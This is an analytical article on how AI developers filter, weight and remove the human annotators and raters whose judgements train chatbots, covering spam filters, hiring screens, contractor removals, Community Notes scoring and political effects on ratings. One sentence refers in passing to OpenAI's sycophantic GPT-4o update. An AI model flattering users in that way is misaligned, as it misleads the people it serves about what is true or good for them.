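The first dataset, DICES-350, holds safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. All 123 annotators rated every conversation, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 annotators as spammers. The second is a survey of 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who answered 16 questions about their experience of the work. Its creators had marked 40 of the workers as spammers. These marks are based on evidence such as attention checks and manual review, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that some could be wrong.

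They ranked the annotators with three methods and removed the lowest scorers, a few more at a time:

- MACE estimates how often each annotator knows the right answer instead of choosing a habitual label.
- CrowdTruth multiplies an annotator's agreement with other annotators by their agreement with the pooled answer. Disagreement about ambiguous items counts for less.
- Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The filter averages it over all of an annotator's colleagues.

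A developer who removes nobody classifies 104 of the 123 DICES annotators correctly, or 85%, because only the 19 spammers are misclassified. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification, and removing an honest annotator subtracts one. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method did better than removing nobody at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed were not marked as spammers.

The results on DICES were a little better. Removing annotators with MACE or kappa worked better than removing nobody, as long as the share removed was below 10%. Both methods did best at 2% to 4%, which is at most five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline.

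Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average answer to each item after filtering with the average among all annotators not marked as spammers. On the survey, the gap between these averages changed little until a method had removed about 5% of the annotators, and then it grew. The spread of answers to each item generally shrank, most of all under CrowdTruth. Removing people at random did not shrink the spread in this way, so the loss depended on which people the methods removed, not just how many.

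They therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%. That limit protects dissenters but leaves most of the spam in place, so a developer with a real spam problem can't solve it with these scores alone. In DICES, a developer could remove six people, leaving at least 13 of the 19 marked spammers. In the survey, a developer could remove ten, leaving at least 30 of the 40.

The methods did badly partly because they were designed to detect the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of honest annotators. The spammers who did stand out had unusually low entropy, meaning they gave the same answer again and again, while honest annotators varied theirs from item to item.

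An experiment with artificial spammers supports this explanation. When the spammers clicked at random, all three methods detected them well. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them in DICES but failed on the survey, where answers to most questions clustered around the same value. Somebody who always gives the most common answer without reading the question agrees with more colleagues than a careful annotator with minority opinions does, so a filter based on agreement can keep the spammer and remove the careful annotator.

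This is the closest these experiments come to measuring a rate of false removal, but someone without a spam mark isn't necessarily a dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues did not examine the politics of the people the filters removed or train a model on the filtered data. Two datasets are too few to establish 5% as a general limit, and the right limit might differ for a project with more spam or less disagreement. Still, the finding means that a developer cannot assume low scorers are mostly careless. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using other kinds of evidence, such as the time an annotator spends on each item or questions whose answers nobody disputes.

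### A separate truth for each group

Filters treat dissent as spam because they allow only one true answer per item. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each group of annotators has its own true label for each item. The model assumes that an annotator either gives their group's label or spams, and it estimates how often each person does which. If a minority group consistently labels a joke as offensive while the majority doesn't, the model can still rate all the minority's members as competent.

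Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. The two groups held different true opinions on some items, and every annotator sometimes spammed. The older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the share of divisive items rose, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority.

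It also estimated each annotator's competence more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues think the older models can lead a developer to mistake good annotators who disagree as a group for poor ones.

NUTMEG needs enough people from each group. If a fifth of the pool belongs to the minority and five people label each item, about a third of the items will get no minority label. In another simulation, the model needed five labels per item to recover a group's opinions with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of the pool. It would have needed more than 15 if the group had made up 10%. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when real disagreement was rare, so some of the separate truths it infers may be spam.

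Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or unfiltered data. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Demographic groups are a rough substitute for shared values, and Ivey and colleagues think opinions in the offensiveness data may not have split by demographic group.

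This model helps a contributor with unusual opinions only if enough others in the same recorded group share them. Suppose a developer records age and gender, and a woman in her thirties has political views that hardly anyone else of her age or gender holds. Her answers differ from what the model infers to be true for her group, so it still counts them as spam. Grouping people by political outlook might protect her, but the developer would then need to know everyone's politics, which is the same information an ideology weight would require. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead developers to collect more personal data, though they think better representation outweighs the risk.

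NUTMEG also leaves open how to use the separate truths. Most language models learn from a single reward score, so a developer who has recovered the minority's opinion must still decide how much weight to give it.

### Checking annotators against themselves

Another way to avoid punishing disagreement is to compare annotators only with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks for this:

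- Temporal consistency: does the annotator give the same answer when the same item comes back later?
- Framing consistency: does the answer stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not?
- Order consistency: does the annotator choose the same response when the two responses swap places?
- Cross-item consistency: do the annotator's answers to different items about the same value fit together?

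For the first three, the score is the share of repeated items on which the two answers match. An annotator choosing between two responses at random would match about half the time. On a 100-point scale, answers within about 15 points of each other can count as a match.

The person weight combines the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a weighted average or the lowest score as options, and the choice can change the weight a great deal. If an annotator scores 0.9 for temporal consistency, 0.8 for framing and 0.4 for order, a plain average gives a weight of 0.7, while taking the lowest score gives 0.4.

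For the temporal check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. They set a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person, but a score based on so few is still imprecise. Over 20 repeats, an annotator who would match their own earlier answers 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%.

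A committed dissenter can get perfect scores on all four checks, but so can a troll who reverses every judgement, because the reversed answers are still consistent with each other. The order check would catch someone who always clicks the response on the left, but a worker who gives every message the same harm rating would pass the first three checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note a similar gap for people who consistently apply their own understanding of a word like "helpful". Agreement filters can catch a lone troll who reverses every judgement but may also remove the dissenter, while consistency checks keep both.

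They also lower the weight of people who answer honestly but form their opinions on the spot. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated an equivalent request in different words 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Their finding that filtering changes harm verdicts relies on a cruder measure than the four checks. They divide the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings, and they count a low ratio as consistent. But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who judges some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous can therefore get a high ratio, while one who rates them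 all alike gets a low one.

The size of the effect on verdicts is uncertain too. According to the main text, removing the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation, which drew five annotators at a time, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts produce the percentage. If it combines both counts, the dataset would have about 150 prompts, and filtering for consistency alone would have flipped about 11% of them. They also do not compare these results with removing a random half of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts flip simply because fewer people are left. Whether consistency weights improve a reward model is, in their words, "an open empirical question".

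The statistical analysis in PluriHarms also gives a reason to doubt that inconsistency is a trait of the annotator. The ratio varied far more between harm themes (estimated variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008). Someone may be erratic about nuclear engineering and steady about cruelty to animals. A single low weight for that person would also discount their steady judgements. A developer could avoid this by dropping or rewriting the items that confuse people.

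## How developers select, filter and remove contributors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all described how they chose the people whose judgements trained their early chatbots. The fullest descriptions date from 2020 to 2023, and outsiders have few ways of knowing how many of those practices developers still use. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, describes OpenAI's hiring for InstructGPT in some detail but reports no further information for GPT-4 or later work.

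### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI tried filtering annotators by agreement before it built InstructGPT. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators and OpenAI researchers chose between the same pairs of summaries. Annotators agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. On comparisons that several people had judged, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Excluding annotators with lower agreement rates did not help.

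For InstructGPT, OpenAI used agreement at an earlier stage, to decide whom to hire. Ouyang and colleagues looked at four things:

- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers
- how well the candidate wrote answers to sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about

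The developers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, but these were soft cut-offs. They made the final choice subjectively, working from anonymised records. They said they could not legally hire by demographic traits, so they used the fourth question to help build a team that could recognise sensitive speech in many areas.

It is hard to tell whether this screen rejected people for poor skills or for their values. Some of the sensitive texts were political or judgemental, but a candidate can notice that a text might upset people without sharing the researchers' politics. Rankings are more likely to depend on values, so the result for a candidate with different values would depend, like a reliability score, on how many of the prompts were political. Ouyang and colleagues do not report that number, how many candidates failed, or what they told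 those candidates.

Annotators who passed the screen were not unusually like-minded. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the second group, whom OpenAI hired without a test. The published data do not show how either group leaned politically. The voluntary survey of annotators had 19 respondents and covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education.

Meta screened candidates more strictly a year later. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chatbot models, describes four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. The third had 31 questions about the quality of different responses, and candidates had to agree with members of Meta's team on at least 27 of them (87%). In the fourth, candidates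 wrote their own responses.

By comparison, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time in the 2020 project on summaries. A bar of 87% is reasonable for questions with clear answers, but on questions of taste or politics it would exclude many competent people, quite possibly including some of Meta's own staff. Meta said it wanted to check candidates against its quality criteria, and someone can apply an employer's criteria without believing in them. But Meta measured this by agreement with its team's preferences, so a candidate who understood the criteria but weighed them differently lost marks just like one who had misunderstood them.

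### Anthropic's checks on writing

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did not filter annotators by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers, so they spot-checked the writing, which was easier than checking their judgments. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset about as useful as a smaller one with heavier checks.

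The researchers mostly invited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who were based in the United States and held the site's "master" qualification. Spot-checks had suggested that the general and international pools produced worse data, though the researchers say they never studied this systematically. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and drew up a list of "select" workers based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They also banned a small number of workers for very low-quality data, but don't explain what counted as very low quality or whether they deleted those workers' earlier judgements.

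The researchers later found that annotators agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The average annotator would have fallen below OpenAI's 75% cut-off, although the tasks were different and perhaps harder to agree on. Reward models trained on the data still did much better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic didn't train on a filtered version for comparison, so we don't know whether filtering would have improved the data.

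Anthropic gave equal weight in training to every comparison it kept, so the 20 or so most prolific workers together had about four times the influence of everyone else combined. It also discarded the comparisons in which annotators had expressed the weakest preference. This removed individual judgements without affecting the same annotator's others, and it relied on annotators' own views of how much the difference mattered.

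A writing check doesn't test whether people share the developer's opinions, so an articulate person with repugnant politics could pass easily. But it can exclude people for their education or first language, because a careful judge who writes poor English might fail. Anthropic invited its select workers to a Slack channel and raised their pay for slower tasks when they pointed out a problem. Its researchers describe no similar channel for the people they left off the list or banned.

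### Removal once the work has begun

Some projects manually review annotators with poor scores before removing them. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a research dataset about what AI agents should disclose, annotators compared two possible actions by an agent and had to explain their choice in writing. The interface warned them about contradictions. The researchers manually reviewed annotators with a high rate of flagged work and removed those whose work they confirmed was poor, along with all their annotations.

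Contractors on much larger commercial projects can lose their work on suspicion of using AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, covers contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that a project can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

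Some contractors review others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation like frequent dashes, and very fast work. The guidelines forbid AI detectors as unreliable, and reviewers should instead judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must also not tell the person under review why they suspect AI, because people who know what reviewers look for can hide their AI use more easily.

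That secrecy is reasonable, because the gaslight trolls got past Ju and colleagues' filters. But contractors can't easily answer an accusation if they don't know what made the reviewer suspicious. Somebody might work fast because they know the subject, or repeat phrases because the task is repetitive. The guidelines call for human judgement, but Cox does not report how often reviewers are wrong.

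One contractor, who admitted using AI, shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies workers for such projects. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. In its statement, Mercor didn't explain how it confirms this or whether the contractor can respond before being removed. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's report.

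These removals are based on conduct. Someone who passes off a chatbot's judgement as their own isn't supplying what the developer pays for, whatever their opinions are. Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies and sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Even if the motive was a sincere objection to AI, a developer could remove the contractor for submitting false ratings without judging the objection.

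Paid annotators don't always know why work has stopped. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a union group and the advocacy organisation TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. It lists loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Because such waits are routine, workers whom a company has dropped without telling them could take a while to realise it.

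The survey also gives a reason to be careful with conduct scores, since a low score may result from how the company organised the work. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey was small, and the groups behind it campaign on behalf of these workers, so the percentages may not hold across the industry.

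### Users whose feedback Meta discarded

Meta has also documented a filter for ordinary users. In August 2022 it opened the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, who could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes training a reward model on 94,428 of these reactions.

The researchers filter users with a method that Ju and colleagues had tested in simulations. The method drops all of a user's feedback if too many of their reactions disagree with a classifier's predictions, on the assumption that the feedback is too noisy or adversarial.

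The filter raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%, and combining those with the filtered user feedback gave 89.2%. The test used only messages on which three annotators all agreed, so it couldn't measure whether the filter helped or hurt on disputed messages, where a sincere dissenter is most likely to disagree with the classifier. The team's default reward model for later training also used safety datasets, and it is unclear from the model's description whether its user feedback was filtered.

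The filter can remove a user on very little evidence. Conversations with any reactions had only two or three on average, so many users probably left just a few. If a user reacts only once and that reaction disagrees with the classifier, their disagreement rate is 100%, and any threshold below that would remove them. Removing that user discards only one label, but removing a regular user would discard many.

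Xu and colleagues do not report the filter's threshold or how many users it removed, and they do not mention notifying those users. The users had accepted terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether people who behave badly in a conversation give bad feedback. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. They then asked crowdworkers to rate the chatbot's replies independently. The table shows how often the crowdworkers considered a reply good.

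| User's reaction to the reply | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

A low percentage beside a complaint means that the crowdworkers tended to agree with it. When people in adversarial conversations complained that a reply was off topic or made no sense, the crowdworkers agreed with them at least as often as with other users. Thumbs-ups and complaints about inappropriate replies were a little less informative when they came from people in adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from these conversations may be genuine. Sending a chatbot abusive messages is therefore weak evidence that a person's ratings are dishonest. The same might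 be true of holding offensive opinions, but this study did not test that.

Developers have disclosed little about how they filter users' clicks. When OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, it did not say whether some users' clicks counted for less. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", a heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply. It recommends choosing signals that are common enough, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, measured for example by whether users come back. These criteria apply to types of reaction, not individual people, so users who like clicking on hearts still have more influence than equally satisfied users who never do.

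Some limits apply to everyone, regardless of reliability. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues accepted only about 200 prompts from each organisation, to keep the uses of the model varied. Users can also exclude themselves. IBTimes Australia reports that consumer ChatGPT plans allow training unless the user opts out. Users who opt out choose a weight of zero for themselves, unlike those Meta removes without notice.

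### Public consultations

Developers also consult the public on how AI systems should behave. They usually exclude particular proposals rather than the people who made them, but these consultations also involve their own ways of deciding whose views matter.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. Participants could also add their own statements. Moderators removed some of the added statements, including duplicates and hateful or nonsensical ones. This is content exclusion, because people whose statements were rejected could still vote on all the others.

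The organisers chose among the remaining statements using a measure of agreement across groups of people with different voting patterns. In simplified form, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. With two groups, if 60% of each agree, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the score is 0.18, however large the first group is. A majority therefore can't get a statement chosen just by outnumbering everyone else, but an opinion that only a small group holds will also score badly.

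For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

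OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposals to change the Model Spec. It reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others, and setting others aside on principle or because they were impractical. It also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political persuasion. Participants' views had the least chance of changing the most authoritative rules, and the project focused on preferences shared across the crowd. An unpopular view could therefore keep its full weight in the data and still not affect the result.

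OpenAI acknowledges that requiring English, along with other criteria it does not list among the limitations, biased the selection of participants. It published the data, so participants can check what the group preferred, but it did not ask them whether the final proposals represented what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

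*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same participants, shows in more detail how minority opinions can disappear. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and wrote their own. The researchers then used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory, largely irrelevant or not really criteria, such as "+1". They filtered individual criteria rather than participants, and about 15,000 criteria remained.

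The full version of the dataset keeps these criteria even when they conflict. When it scores a chatbot's answer, each criterion that the answer meets contributes:

average rating × n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of people who rated the criterion. Participants never saw criteria that others had written, so n is 1 for those. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 points. One that 16 people rated 10 contributes 20, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Sixteen people together therefore have only twice the influence of one, so a lone dissenter has much more weight than each of the sixteen.

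The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On average, participants who rated the criteria favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. The core version includes neither. Its criteria instead call for warning of legal risks, challenging the stereotype and mentioning the benefits of women in leadership, and they rule out job adverts aimed at men.

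Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. The two versions' predictions matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers on 75% and 76% of comparisons. That test measures agreement with the average participant, so it couldn't show what people outside the mainstream lost. CoVal is a research release, which Hitzig and colleagues present as a tool for studying disagreement.

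### How Community Notes scores its raters

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is unusually open about how it discounts contributors. Volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes both the algorithm and the data, so anyone can check them. The system works as follows:

1. Applicants need an account in good standing that is at least six months old and a verified phone number. X admits new contributors every week in a randomised process, according to an X official's testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available at openparliament.ca. The official put the number of contributors at 800,000.
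2. Contributors rate notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0.
3. A new rater's ratings can count only after they have made at least 10. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains that the system needs this much data to assess how similarly a person rates notes to other people.
4. The algorithm estimates how helpful each note is after accounting for the viewpoints of its raters. X shows a note publicly if this estimate is high enough.
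5. The algorithm scores the raters on their record, drops those with low scores, and estimates the notes' helpfulness again.

The fourth step uses this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The average of all ratings is μ, and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater and the note have positions f_u and f_n on the same scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note's helpfulness score is i_n. The algorithm infers the positions from which raters agree on which notes, so nobody has to state their politics.

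The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the actual ratings, but it penalizes large values of i more than large values of f. It therefore attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoints. *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, points out that a note gets a high score only if people find it helpful more often than their viewpoints would predict.

Suppose μ is 0.5, no rater is unusually generous or strict, and every rater is at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale. Ignoring the penalties, two notes might score like this:

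| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 | 90, all of whom find it helpful | 50, of whom 75% find it helpful |
| Raters at −1 | 10, none of whom find it helpful | 50, of whom 75% find it helpful |
| Overall share finding it helpful | 90% | 75% |
| Note's position, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score, i_n | 0 | 0.25 |

Raters' viewpoints explain every rating of Note A. The formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on one side and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the other, so none of the ratings are attributed to the note's helpfulness. Note B is less popular overall but gets the higher score because both sides like it.

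The algorithm estimates everyone's outlook and uses it to interpret their ratings, not to give people less weight for their ideology. A strongly partisan rater can have a lot of influence by approving a note that their side would usually reject.

The fifth step treats raters less evenly. It uses the rater helpfulness score, which is a trust score, meaning a running record of past behaviour used to decide whether a person's later input counts. The score depends mainly on how often the person's ratings matched the final verdict on a note. Under the published rules, raters who match less than about two-thirds of the time are dropped. According to Community Notes, these scores give more influence to people with a good track record.

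If a rater has judged 30 notes that reached a clear verdict and matched it on 18, or 60%, they fall short of two-thirds and their ratings no longer count. Even if all 12 mismatches were about immigration, their ratings of notes about faked celebrity photos stop counting too. The score works like the reliability scores described earlier, except that the standard is agreement between opposing sides instead of a simple majority. It therefore penalizes people most when they disagree with both sides, even if they have thought their opinion through.

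Because X publishes the code and data, a rater with enough technical skill could work out why their ratings stopped counting. None of the documents discussed above on paid annotators or chatbot users gives them a comparable way to find out.

Requiring agreement across viewpoints also makes it easier to block notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the notes that were actually helpful, and was very sensitive to polarisation and to raters favouring their own group. A coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress particular helpful notes. These results suggest that a rule meant to stop majorities from dominating can give a determined minority a near-veto, but because they come from simulated behaviour, they don't show how often this happens on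 X.

In 2025, X began allowing AI systems to write notes, while people continued to rate them. Developers can use these ratings as preference data to train better note-writing models. If they use only the ratings that count under X's rules, people excluded by the helpfulness score also lose their influence over what those models learn to write. It is not clear from X's documentation of the scores whether developers do this or restore the excluded ratings before training.

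## Political views in annotation and what an ideology weight would do

Community Notes estimates raters' political outlook to interpret their ratings. An ideology weight would use a similar estimate to make some people's ratings count less. Its effect would depend on how much people's politics change their judgements. Researchers have measured this for offensive posts and chatbot answers.

### Ratings of offensive posts

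In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to rate how offensive and how racist social media posts were. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords. About 29% of participants were conservative and 59% were liberal.

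The table shows how ratings correlated with political leaning. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals.

| Type of post | Offensiveness | Racism |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced against Black people | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| African American English | not significant | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearwords | 0.17 | not significant |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Political leaning therefore accounts for about 19% of the variation in ratings of how racist the prejudiced posts were, but only 3% of the variation in ratings of how offensive swearing was.

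Giving conservatives less weight would also make a filter stricter about racial prejudice but more tolerant of swearing, even if the developer wanted only one of these changes.

In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Sap and colleagues do not report political leaning as a significant predictor for the prejudiced posts, so the clearest political difference in the first study rests on five hand-picked examples. But this time conservatives did rate the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

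Specific beliefs predicted ratings better than political leaning did. In the first study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. The same relationship appeared in the second study but was weaker.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

In a more recent study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a small language model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

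Participants judged each answer on five measures. The table compares conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating with liberals', after accounting for country, gender, age and ethnicity. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Measure | Conservatives' odds relative to liberals' | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.94 | No |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | No |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | No |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | Yes |
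| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 | Yes |

The two significant differences are modest. If a liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, a similar conservative would have a 56% chance. The gap sounds larger in the abstract, which reports that conservatives rated answers 27.9% higher on emotional awareness. That figure is a difference in odds, not ratings, and in the detailed results it applies to sensitivity, not emotional awareness.

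Politics made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, although gender did, with men having 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating. People on the same political side also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Knowing an annotator's politics would therefore do little to help a developer predict how that person would rate a particular answer.

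The study could have missed small political differences because it had only 208 conservatives, compared with 587 liberals. Prompts about immigration or religion might also divide people more than these prompts about gender did.

### Models trained on one political side

Ali and colleagues also trained separate versions of seven language models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, using the same number of ratings from each side. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness, which the researchers describe as about 5 percentage points. For comparison, training on everybody's ratings raised the score by 0.083 over no training.

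Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 85% of them. But if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as liberals would, it would give higher scores to models trained on liberals' ratings, even if most users didn't find those models more understanding.

The two versions did not differ significantly in toxicity. This doesn't show what training on each side's toxicity ratings would do, because both were trained only on ratings of emotional awareness. Still, the two sides' toxicity ratings were so similar that a large difference seems unlikely.

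The experiment compares the most extreme weights possible, since each model learned from only one side. An ideology weight in a mixed pool would usually have a smaller effect. If effects are proportional to each side's share, removing the conservatives from a pool that was 80% liberal and 20% conservative would change the emotional awareness score by only about 0.01.

How the researchers combined ratings seems to have mattered more. Compared with an untrained model, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority rating reduced it by 0.158. Training only on answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, perhaps partly because raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the answers, which left little data.

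Neither study measured support for denying others equal rights. Most conservatives don't hold that view, and people who call themselves liberal can hold it about a group they dislike. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how people with illiberal views would judge recipes, summaries or even most political answers.

### Selecting people and reweighting them

Sap and colleagues note that some developers of hate speech datasets selected crowdworkers for their liberal ideology, while others gave annotators detailed definitions to follow. Researchers have still found racial bias against African American English in some of these datasets, so selecting annotators for their politics doesn't guarantee the result a developer wants.

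Selecting annotators for their politics is different from reweighting people who already contribute. A developer can change a weight later, or compare two models trained with different weights, but cannot recover what a rejected applicant would have said.

Asking potential raters about their politics can make a pool more balanced or more uniform, depending on how the developer uses the answers. Sap and colleagues and Ali and colleagues both used recruitment to get a politically varied group of raters.

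### Three ways to estimate someone's ideology

To compute an ideology weight, a developer needs an estimate of each contributor's views. One possible formula is:

w_a = 1 − d · q_a

Here q_a is the estimated probability that contributor a holds the unwanted view, and d is the discount for someone who certainly holds it. If d is 0.8, a contributor with a probability of 1 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.6.

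The simplest way to estimate q_a is to ask people about their political views. Ali and colleagues used five categories from liberal to conservative and let participants decline to answer. That works in a survey where nothing depends on the answer. But annotators who know that one answer will reduce their influence have a reason to give a different one, so the weighting would mainly reduce the influence of people who are honest or don't know about it. The categories are also too broad to identify illiberal views, and the same label can mean different things in different countries.

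A questionnaire can cover more specific beliefs. Sap and colleagues measured seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, traditionalism and support for the freedom to say offensive things. They also used single-question versions for each attitude, which a developer could easily add to an annotator's sign-up form.

Choosing the right questions is hard, though. Someone may believe that the law should allow hateful speech and still find it repugnant, but a weight based on the free speech questions would discount their ratings along with those of people who agree with the speech. The developer must also choose a cut-off. For one analysis, Sap and colleagues divided annotators into high and low scorers at the average. This method always produces a group of high scorers, even if none of the annotators hold extreme views.

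The third option is to infer ideology from people's judgements without asking them anything. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) mentions two techniques that can reveal political sides in data: the rating model behind Community Notes and the grouping of similar voters on Polis. A developer could then identify which side each contributor resembles and give less weight to everyone on one side.

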